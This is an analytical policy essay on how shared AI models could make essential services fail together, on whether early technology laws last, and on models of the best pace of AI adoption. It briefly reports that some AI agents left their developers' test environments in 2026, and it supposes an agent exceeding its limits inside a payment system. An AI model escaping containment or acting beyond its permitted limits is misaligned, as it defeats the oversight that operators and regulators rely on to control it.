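An exercise at one water utility shows whether that utility can manage without its AI scheduler, but not what would happen if every utility in the region lost the same scheduler at the same time. A utility short of trained staff can normally borrow a few from its neighbours, but in a shared failure the neighbours would need their own staff.

A failure can affect several services in two ways. A single cause can disrupt each of them directly, as when ten schedulers stop because they all run on one supplier's model. A failure can also pass from one service to the next, as when a bad switching decision on the grid cuts power to a waterworks. Thapa and colleagues call the second kind a cross-system cascade and warn that shared software and data can spread it along routes that do not appear on a map of pipes and power lines. Most of the available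 evidence, however, concerns failures with a common cause.

### What services have in common

Suppliers train their models on much of the same text, so models from different companies can have the same blind spots. If little of that text describes an old type of valve, every utility that owns one may get the same bad advice. The fault can stay hidden until something triggers it everywhere at once, such as a cold spell that freezes the valves across a region.

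Updates are a more obvious way for a failure to spread. When a supplier replaces its model, every customer who has not arranged to keep the old version gets any new fault on the same day. Cloud services are another. If a data centre fails, the models running there stop, and a utility's backup model from a second supplier may be running there too.

The best figures on this come from a survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, as reported in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the Financial Times. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. This figure doesn't show how much work depends on each supplier, and only about 100 firms answered in full. Just 24% of firms said they understood their outside AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's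 own assurances. If fifty banks accept the same assurance from the same supplier, all fifty are relying on a single check.

Using a model for different jobs only partly protects against shared failures. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes European Central Bank (ECB) research which found that one technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. An outage stops both a fraud detector and an investment tool that run on the same model, but a gap in the model's knowledge affects fewer uses, since a model that misunderstands old valves may still be good at spotting fraud.

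### Ten utilities and one model

If ten utilities each have a 1% chance of an AI failure in any month, the expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1 a month, whether or not their systems are related. But if all ten use one model and every failure comes from a fault in that model, there is a 1% chance each month that all ten fail.

The chance of a large failure, in which five or more of the ten utilities fail, is about 1 in 41 million if their systems are independent, but 1 in 100 if they share one model. With independent systems, the chance that exactly *k* utilities fail is C(10, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* utilities from ten. Adding this up for *k* from five to ten gives the 1 in 41 million figure.

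| | Independent faults | One tenth of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per month | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that any utility fails | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 1 in 41 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Real services probably resemble the middle column, where each utility has a 0.9% chance of a fault of its own and a 0.1% chance of one that affects every utility. Even this small overlap makes a large failure about 40,000 times as likely as it would be with independent systems. Regulators therefore have reason to worry about models failing together, even if they usually fail separately.

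The table also shows why the danger is easy to miss. Each utility's own records show about one failure every eight years in all three columns. At least one utility has a failure in about one month in ten if the systems are independent, but in only one month in a hundred if they share a model. An official who counted the months with failures would therefore conclude that sharing was safer.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

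Researchers call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that this dependence can do harm even when the algorithm does not fail.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own staff instead, it would often get their first choice. When two equally good rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice of one is better on average than the second choice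 of the other. The firms lose this benefit of an independent ranking when they both use the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than two firms' hiring staff, and that each firm would be right to choose for itself, but that leaves the firms with worse recruits overall if both use it. This happens only when the algorithm's advantage is small enough, because a nearly perfect ranking would pick the two best people anyway.

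This result applies more naturally to banks, which compete for the same borrowers, than to waterworks. Waterworks do not compete for the correct chlorine dose, so a model that improves the dose at each one improves the average. Even in hiring, the overall loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much firms in one kind of hiring market can lose by following shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for some other models of monoculture. An average can also hide bad outcomes for some people, such as an applicant whom every bank refuses because they all use the same score.

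A bank that chooses a different supplier from its rivals may still share their failures, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

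Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. Exam writers choose tempting wrong answers, so people would also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. Some answer keys contain mistakes, and the best models would all be marked down for giving the same correct answer. The models are also old. More importantly for the ten utilities, the study's main measure covers only cases where both models failed, so it shows how similar their mistakes are but not how often they fail at the same time.

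Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each of 20 employers picked a model at random, used it to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen interviewees at random, that share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably unsuitable, and 20 careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. But if banks screened borrowers in this way, a person whom one bank's model wrongly rejected would be more likely to be wrongly rejected by the next bank too.

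In the same study, Kim and colleagues found that a model used to judge other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. If a benefits office uses a second model to check its agent, the second model won't flag the errors they share, so an official will see no disagreement to investigate.

### Two outages

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cites the incident in *Agents of change* (2026) as a case where the fix itself caused the disruption. She wants authorities to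 treat simultaneous failures at several firms as more likely than they used to.

In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, took down websites and apps in many countries for much of a day. The fault could disrupt firms that had made no mistakes themselves. Morrison Foerster notes that the outage affected numerous financial firms and showed how deeply British finance depends on a few suppliers.

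The Amazon outage is close to what would happen if a cloud company hosting an AI model failed, and a regulator can plan for that without a theory of how models behave. The CrowdStrike outage is a looser comparison because CrowdStrike's software ran so deep inside Windows that a fault could stop the whole computer. No update to an AI assistant that can only read documents could do that, and an operator can sometimes stay on the old version.

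Both outages were also obvious. A model that became slightly worse at judging benefit claims could go unnoticed for months while affecting claimants at every office that uses it. So these cases are good evidence that one update or one data centre can disable many services, but they are almost no evidence about subtler errors that services share because they use the same model.

Breeden raises the possibility of systems that would let one bank take over another's basic functions in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks have planned to do since 2022. She also asks whether important firms need completely separate backup systems. Either arrangement would work against a fault at one bank, but would work against a fault in an AI model only if the second bank or the backup system did not depend on the same model.

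### Whether AI agents would trade alike

Financial markets could suffer a shared failure without any system breaking down. For example, 100,000 savers might each have an AI agent instructed to move their money if their bank looks unsafe. If the agents all read a worrying rumour in the same minute and followed their instructions, they could drain a bank that would have survived had its customers taken a few days to decide. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a similar risk in November, that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and cause harm even when each one works as intended.

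The Bank has begun to test how likely this is. In April 2026 Breeden rejected the Treasury Committee's "wait-and-see" criticism and said the Bank was running simulations. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), these focus on herding, where traders copy one another or react alike, worsening a fall in prices. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that by October the Bank was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on the sector.

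The simulations are part of a joint project with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an artificial market in which language models act as portfolio managers, and researchers compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will study how the models interpret information, divide up their money and respond to limits, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. They also plan to test ways of changing the models' behaviour. In June 2026 the project was still under way and BIS had reported no results.

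Other simulations suggest that the answer will depend on the kind of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an ECB research bulletin by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), compares investors that learn by trial and error with investors run by language models, each deciding whether to withdraw its money from a fund. The two kinds behaved very differently in the same economic conditions, and the bulletin concludes that the design of the AI may matter as much to stability as the state of the economy. A rule that treated all trading agents as equally prone to herding would therefore be premature.

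There is still some time to find out whether one failure can spread, because few firms have given AI agents broad autonomy. In the British survey, only 2% of the firms that answered in full had done so, while 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions and 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled. 凤凰网 reports that fewer than one firm in ten expected agents to carry out trades within a year, and that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades by itself. Breeden warns that this could change quickly, and suggests studying safeguards such as market-wide circuit breakers that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

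Agents may also act outside the limits people set for them. In 2026, some left their developers' test environments. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents as further evidence that agents are hard to control, individually or in groups.

### The case for sharing a good model

The obvious remedy is to make services use different models, but this makes testing and repair harder. Ten small utilities with ten different systems need ten sets of tests and ten repairs, and some will have nobody who can do either. If they share a model, the supplier can fix a fault for all ten once any of them discovers it.

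Whether this outweighs the danger of a joint failure depends on how much less often the shared model fails and how much more damage each utility's failure does when all ten fail together. If the ten independent systems each fail in one month in 100, as before, and a better shared model fails in one month in 1,000, sharing cuts the expected number of failures from 0.1 a month to 0.01. It also raises the chance of five or more at once from 1 in 41 million to 1 in 1,000. The shared model does less harm on average unless each utility's failure is more than ten times as damaging when all ten fail together. That is hard to believe for late water bills but quite possible for drinking water, since the region has enough emergency tankers for only two towns.

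A supplier can keep much of the benefit of an update and avoid some of the risk by releasing it in stages. If one utility gets the new version a week before the others, a fault that appears in that week affects one utility instead of ten. Regulators who supervise suppliers directly could require this. But security repairs cannot always wait a week. Breeden points out that once a supplier publishes a repair, attackers can study it to find the weakness it fixes, then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. A sensible rule would let urgent security repairs go out faster and require suppliers to be able to reverse them.

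Kim and colleagues' results weaken the case for requiring utilities to buy from different AI suppliers. A second supplier protects a utility if the first goes bankrupt or releases a bad update, but its model may make many of the same mistakes. A utility gets more independence by using a different kind of backup, such as a chlorine sensor with a fixed alarm limit or a scheduler who can still plan the day on paper.

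### The incident data that would settle it

Regulators could measure how much of the risk is shared if operators reported AI failures in enough detail. A useful report would include when the fault began, when someone noticed it, the model and its version, the cloud service it ran on, any update in the previous few days, and whether the fallback worked. The regulator would then ask other users of the same model whether they had the same fault, including any that staff caught before it did harm.

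It would also need to know who uses which model, because ten failures among twelve users mean something very different from ten among a thousand. The supplier registers that British financial firms must submit each year from March 2027 should help. Regulators of water, power and health care would need similar registers, which should cover models inside other companies' products.

With both sets of records, a regulator could compare pairs of operators. If pairs using the same model fail in the same week far more often than pairs using different models, the model or its updates are probably the cause. If pairs using different models also fail together more often than expected by chance, the cause may be a shared cloud service or a weakness the models share, and the regulator should be able to tell which from the reports.

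A cluster of failures with a shared cause would stand out quickly. If 100 utilities had independent systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given month, five or more should fail in the same month about once in 24 years. One such month would justify an investigation, and two within a few years would be strong evidence of a shared cause.

Finding no cluster is much less informative than finding one. By the rule of three, which gave the benefits office its 30,000 cases, five years without a shared failure show only that the chance of one is below about 5% a month. That limit is fifty times the shared risk in the middle column of the ten-utility table. Pooling five years of records on 20 widely used AI products would lower the limit to 0.25%, if the products are similar enough to count together, but that is still too high to rule out the risk in the middle column.

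Regulators therefore cannot rely on incidents alone to learn whether one failure can spread across services. They could also test the models that utilities use on the same few hundred unusual situations, such as a failed sensor during a flood or a manual that contradicts the instruments, and count how often several models are dangerously wrong in the same situation. The multiple-choice tests do not measure this. If most of the dangerous errors are common to several suppliers' models, a utility should spend its backup money on sensors and trained staff before it pays for a second model.

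## Whether early technology rules last

If regulators need years of incident reports to learn how AI fails, any rules they write before then will rest partly on guesses. Opponents of early rules say such guesses age badly. Earlier technology laws offer some evidence, although selected examples can support either side. The four main cases below are a law that became outdated, one that legislators replaced before it took effect, one that lasted at a high cost, and one whose main features have survived for a century.

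### Utah's digital signatures

In February 1995, Utah became the first government to pass a comprehensive law on digital signatures, according to the Deseret News article *Utah Law Making Digital Waves Around World*. The law made a digitally signed document as binding as a signed paper one, so people could file tax returns, court records or loan papers electronically.

The act gave this status to only one technique, public key cryptography. The signer has a private key and a matching public key. Software uses the private key to make a code from the document, and anyone with the public key can check who made the code and whether the document has changed since. A trusted third party, called a certification authority, confirms whose public key it is. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* notes that the act originally endorsed the X.509 certificate format.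 Critics objected that a few companies owned patents on the cryptography, and that writing it into law would discourage other methods.

Congress took a different approach in 2000, when a new federal law defined an electronic signature simply as an electronic sound or symbol (BizWest, 2000). Palmer, whose company sold a more secure kind of signature, told BizWest that pressing the number nine on his phone could count. That same year, the Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) ended the requirement that a state agency act as a certification authority. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* names the federal law, along with a uniform law for the states, as a main reason for the Utah act's downfall. Utah repealed the act through a bill its legislature took up in 2006.

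Utah's legislators chose a sound technology but overestimated how many signatures needed it. The National Notary Association says it is widely regarded as among the safest, and ordinary websites still use X.509 certificates. The legislators' more general idea, that an electronic signature can bind the person who makes it, survived in federal law.

The mistake probably did little harm, because Utah did not ban other kinds of signature. A law that made every hospital use one method of explaining its AI model's decisions could do far more harm if a better method came along. But the federal approach has a drawback too. If pressing a phone key counts as a signature, a court may still have to work out who pressed it.

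### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in May 2024. It applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about people, including those on loans, health care, housing and government services. The law required suppliers and operators to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they only moved the date to June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop the act, and the US Justice Department intervened (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*). On 27 April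 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that legislators then introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The governor had signed it by 14 May. The table draws on comparisons in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*.

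| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Systems that make an important decision or are a "substantial factor" in it | Systems that "materially influence" an important decision |
| Main duties | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Notice, an explanation of bad outcomes, correction of data and human review |
| Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
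| Liability | Joint, so one company could owe the full amount | Shared according to fault |
| Start date | February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

At the beginning of December 2026, neither the Colorado AI Act nor its replacement had applied to anyone. The state's attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His office published a draft on 11 August and accepted comments until 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay the replacement. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected it to start on time.

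The harm from this episode is hard to estimate. Companies that prepared early for the impact assessments did work that Colorado no longer requires. Loan applicants and patients will get weaker protection than they would have had under the original act, and will get it almost eleven months later.

The main duty in Colorado's 2024 AI act already concerned an outcome, discrimination, and didn't prescribe a technique. Much of the law replacing it consists of procedures. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly convincing when it describes the new law as shifting the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. Davis Polk lists the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the detailed disclosures among the most controversial parts of the old act. This means the dispute was mostly about how much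 companies should have to do, so Colorado is weak evidence that better models make laws obsolete. It is stronger evidence that a law passed without settled political support may not last until it takes effect. The EU also postponed its high-risk rules shortly before they were due to apply, though it kept most of their content.

### The EU's data protection regulation

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and applied it from May 2018. It requires companies to protect personal data "by design and default" and gives people rights over their data, but largely leaves the technical methods to the companies. It is still in force, which is longer than critics of early rules might expect, though its costs may have been large.

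In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Every three months they recorded which apps were available, and they estimated usage from installations and the number of user ratings. They sometimes took months to discover a new app, so they compared apps that had been out for the same length of time.

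| Measure | Change after the GDPR applied |
|---|---|
| Apps leaving the store | From about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 at the peak |
| New apps | Down 47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | Down 43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | Down 40.0% |
| Usage of new apps, relative to the number of Android users | Down 45.3% |
| Usage of new apps, without that adjustment | Down 32.4% |

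The apps that left had only about 3% of total usage, so most people would hardly have missed them. The missing new apps could matter more. Usage fell by almost the same percentage as the number of apps. If developers could have predicted which apps would succeed, they would have abandoned only their weakest ideas, and usage would have fallen much less. Janßen and colleagues therefore conclude that success was close to unpredictable and that many useful apps never appeared. They estimate that users will lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run. The evidence that success was unpredictable is less clear in the last row of the table and in the number of successful apps, which fell somewhat less than the total.

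The study also has no control group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the regulation affected developers everywhere, but a cause unrelated to EU law could produce the same pattern. In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) think the study probably overestimates the departures because it doesn't account for Google's own removal of outdated apps. They point out that Apple's store did not shrink in the same way. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, since Janßen and colleagues found a similar fall in Apple's store.

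Even if every figure is right, the study can't show whether the GDPR was worth its cost, because it measures costs and puts no value on privacy. Before the GDPR, about 50% of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts. Afterwards about 44% did, though the share was already falling. Janßen and colleagues say policymakers should weigh their estimate against the regulation's other aims.

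Broad duties can be expensive because companies have to work out what the duties require. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers, and 36% said that not knowing the regulation's details made it hard to comply. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One developer had withdrawn several small apps partly because the legal situation was uncertain. A large bank can pay lawyers to interpret a broad duty on AI, but a three-person company that sells scheduling software to water utilities might leave the market.

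### Aviation

Aviation is a more encouraging example. The United States passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. It required aircraft to have airworthiness certificates, pilots to have licences, and the government to investigate accidents and publish their causes. All three requirements remain, but regulators have rewritten the technical standards many times as wooden biplanes gave way to jets, partly in response to what accident investigations found.

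The 1926 act also had the support of aircraft makers and airlines, which wanted federal regulation because much of the public was afraid to fly. AI rules often lack such support, because AI suppliers already have willing customers.

Certification has had a serious weakness with designs that change gradually. US regulators approved the first Boeing 737 in 1967, and in 2017 they approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to the same certificate. New flight control software on the MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI system can change more in a year than the 737 did in decades, so a licence for AI in a power station would need a much stricter rule about which changes require new approval.

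### Rules on techniques, outcomes and duties

Utah's experience supports the common advice to regulate outcomes or duties instead of techniques. So does SR 11-7, the US guidance on bank models, which lasted fifteen years by requiring independent checks without prescribing how to build a model. But vague duties are hard to enforce. To penalise a bank for failing to take reasonable care, an official has to show what a careful bank would have done with a type of model that courts may never have considered, and the bank has to guess the same thing beforehand.

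Colorado's replacement law has some of this vagueness. Byte Back (2026) reports that the attorney general's draft rules had to set out when AI "materially influences" a decision and what counts as "meaningful human review". His office also said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is undefined and does not bind future enforcement. He wants companies to have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules come out. Consumer groups, including EPIC, want stronger rules.

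Small differences in wording can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a loan officer studies an AI system's recommendation and the applicant's file, then makes the decision. California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover AI only if it substantially replaces human judgement, so they probably wouldn't cover this system. Colorado's law covers AI that only assists, provided its output affects the result. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's test depends on whether the reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. A regulator would have to look closely at the officer's daily work to know whether it meets those conditions.

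A duty can be precise without depending on the technology. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires an operator that refuses someone a loan or benefit with the help of AI to explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days. It also requires operators to keep records for three years, and suppliers to tell them about updates likely to affect the system's performance. An inspector can check compliance without knowing how the model works. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and that duty has lasted through several generations of credit models. Colorado lets a lender use its existing federal notice if that notice also meets the new requirements.

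But an operator can perform such duties perfectly and still treat people badly. Suppose a benefits office refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly, and sends every explanation on time. If a tenth of those 500 people ask for a review, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, 40 people get their benefits and 460 do not. Colorado also requires the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could further reduce the number of corrections. A regulator could address this by auditing a random sample of refusals and setting a maximum error rate. This would limit the harm directly, but only if auditors can agree on which refusals are wrong.

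### Testing the argument on AI laws

Colorado's law could provide better evidence than the GDPR did, because researchers can compare the state with neighbours that have no similar law. To see whether the law helps, they could audit refusals of loans and benefits in Colorado and these neighbours, counting how many were wrong and how many the operator later corrected. To measure the law's costs, they could track spending on staff and the number of AI products on sale. The comparison would fail if suppliers gave every state the version they built for Colorado. Researchers also need figures from before 1 January 2027, which they may have to reconstruct from old applications.

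Legislatures could find out whether AI rules become outdated by recording the reason for every amendment, such as a new ability of the models, an unexpected cost, unclear wording or a court ruling. Some parts of Colorado's law look likely to become outdated. For example, it exempts spell-checkers, and exempts spreadsheets only if they need human analysis and do not use machine learning, foundation models or large language models. Software companies are already building AI into ordinary office programs, so legislators may soon have to revise these exemptions. If changes in models also force them to rewrite the 30-day explanation or the record-keeping duty, opponents of early rules will have a strong case. If those duties last through several generations of models and only the list of exempt tools needs updating, the lesson will be to keep such lists out of statutes and let regulators maintain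 them.

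## Whether faster progress calls for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that faster progress can call for slower adoption of some technologies, even though a service that waits a year gives up more when AI models improve quickly. The paper concludes that adoption should be gradual when harm is hard to undo and society learns about it over time. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replies that people may discover some harms only by using AI, in which case they would learn nothing about those harms by waiting.

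Both papers are mathematical models, so their conclusions depend on their assumptions. A small example shows which assumptions matter most.

### Two periods and a hidden fault

Suppose a health service can use an AI tool that prepares medication lists for patients leaving hospital. Using it in every hospital yields a benefit of 10 per period, over two periods. There is a 10% chance that the tool has a hidden fault, which would cause harm of 60 per period. The net benefit per period is 10 if the tool is sound and −50 if it is faulty. Before anyone knows whether the tool is faulty, a period of full use is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 on average.

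If the health service adopts the tool everywhere and the fault shows during the first period, it would like to stop using it. If it can stop, the second period is worth 10 with a probability of 0.9 and nothing otherwise, an average of 9, so the total is 4 + 9 = 13. If it cannot stop, perhaps because the pharmacists who used to prepare the lists have left, the second period is worth only 4 and the total is 8.

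The health service could instead wait one period. If laboratory testing reveals the fault in the meantime, waiting is worth 0 + 9 = 9. If only real use can reveal it, the health service starts the second period knowing no more than before, and waiting is worth 0 + 4 = 4.

It could also run a pilot at a tenth of its hospitals. Suppose the pilot always reveals a fault if there is one, but the pilot hospitals cannot then stop using the tool. The first period is worth a tenth of 4, or 0.4. There is a 0.9 probability that the tool is sound, in which case every hospital uses it in the second period for a gain of 10, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9. There is a 0.1 probability that it is faulty, in which case the pilot hospitals lose a tenth of 50, or 5, which subtracts 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The expected total is 0.4 + 9 − 0.5 = 8.9.

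Now suppose the tool improves so much that, in the second period, its benefit doubles to 20 and the harm from a fault doubles to 120. A faulty tool is then worth −100 in that period.

| Choice | Original stakes | Second period doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere, stop if the fault shows | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 18 = 22 |
| Adopt everywhere, unable to stop | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Wait, and testing reveals the fault | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 + 18 = 18 |
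| Wait, but only use reveals the fault | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Pilot at a tenth of hospitals, unable to stop there | 0.4 + 9 − 0.5 = 8.9 | 0.4 + 18 − 1 = 17.4 |

The value of being able to stop has risen from 5 (13 minus 8) to 10 (22 minus 12), because stopping avoids the second period's loss, which growth has doubled from 50 to 100. A health service that expects rapid progress should therefore pay more for a fallback than one that expects slow progress.

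Growth also strengthens the case for waiting, but only if the health service could not stop using the model after adopting it. If it could not stop, waiting for a test beats full adoption by 1 at first and by 6 after the stakes double. If it can stop, adopting now beats waiting by 4 in both columns, because waiting only gives up the first period's benefit.

These are averages, and a cautious government would also look at the worst outcome. With the original stakes, full adoption without a way to stop can lose 100 over the two periods, while the pilot can lose at most 10.

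### Why growth can justify delay

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". Each sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to how good the technology has become, and only some of these sectors can return to the old technology.

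In this model, society can learn whether a disaster is coming only by waiting. If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then μ changes over time at the rate −λμ(1 − μ) as long as no disaster has occurred. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a starting probability of 20% and an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

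A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from being unable to go back. If the two technologies suit the sector equally well, the condition is:

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [ Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ) ]

Here Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates. η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, the damage is δ times the sector's output, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The first term in the brackets is the old technology's output, which the sector loses for good. The second is the damage minus what the new technology still produces.

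Faster growth raises the present value of a lasting loss, because that value is calculated by dividing by ρ − gₙ, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4% and compare growth of 2.6% and 3.8% a year. A net loss of 1 that grows with the technology forever has a present value of 1 / 0.014, or about 71, at the slower rate and 1 / 0.002, or 500, at the faster one. The benefits grow too, but most of them lie far in the future, so society can postpone adoption and lose only a small part of them.

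They let damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and assume that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years with slower growth and almost 60 with faster growth. Their formula gives these shares of sectors along the way, if no disaster happens:

| Years since the start | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
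| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |

Faster growth speeds up adoption slightly at first, because the new technology soon becomes much better than the old one. It slows adoption only later, when the remaining sectors are those where a disaster would do the most damage.

These periods depend heavily on the 20-year average wait for a disaster, which is the model's measure of how fast society learns, and they are not forecasts for AI. If the average wait were two years, the same formula would give full adoption after about 12 years with slower growth and 13 with faster growth. The speed of learning then matters far more than the speed of progress, which supports spending money on incident reports and tests.

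The finding that faster growth calls for slower adoption also depends on the damage being large and increasing with the technology's abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth calls for more adoption when damages are smaller than the new technology's output. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) reaches the same result for damages that are large but fixed. They argue that many of the feared harms from AI increase with its abilities.

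Essential services face both kinds of harm. A wrong chlorine dose can harm only the people a waterworks supplies, however capable the model that chose it. But if an agent exceeds its limits inside a payment system, a more capable agent can do more damage before anyone stops it. In the two-period example, suppose the second-period benefit doubles to 20 but the loss from a fault stays at 60. Adopting without a way to stop is then worth 4 + 14 = 18, and waiting for a test is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so growth removes the small advantage that waiting had before.

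Without regulation, companies in this model adopt AI too quickly because they count only the damage they bear themselves. A tax on early use could correct this, but a single rate for every sector cannot change which sectors go first. If banks would bear little of the harm their AI could do, they may adopt it before sectors where it is much safer. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider barring the sectors with the greatest potential for harm from using AI until a set date, while leaving the others free to adopt it. They see the EU's list of high-risk uses as a similar approach. They also say that faster adoption may become the better choice if rules can prevent harmful uses, so restricting what a tool may do can partly replace delaying its use.

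### If only use reveals the harm

Gans also uses a two-period model. Full use of AI brings a benefit *b* in each period and, with probability μ, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Society chooses the share *x* of possible uses in which to adopt AI in the first period. He assumes that if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period is also *x*. If nobody finds any harm, the probability that AI is harmful falls to μ(1 − *x*) / (1 − μ*x*). With the example's 10%, adopting AI in half of its uses and finding no harm lowers the probability to 5.3%. Adopting it in all of them would show for certain whether it is harmful.

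If society can undo adoption, full use from the start is worth *b* − μ*d* + β(1 − μ)*b*, where β is the weight of the second period relative to the first. This is positive when:

μ < (1 + β)*b* / (*d* + β*b*)

(The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from the payoff.)

With a benefit of 10, damage of 60 and equal weight on both periods, the limit is 20 / 70, or about 29%. A government that ignored learning would adopt only if μ were below 10 / 60, or about 17%. If μ is 20%, society on average loses 2 in the first period but gains 0.8 × 10 = 8 in the second, because it keeps the tool only if it is sound. Adoption is therefore worth 6 overall.

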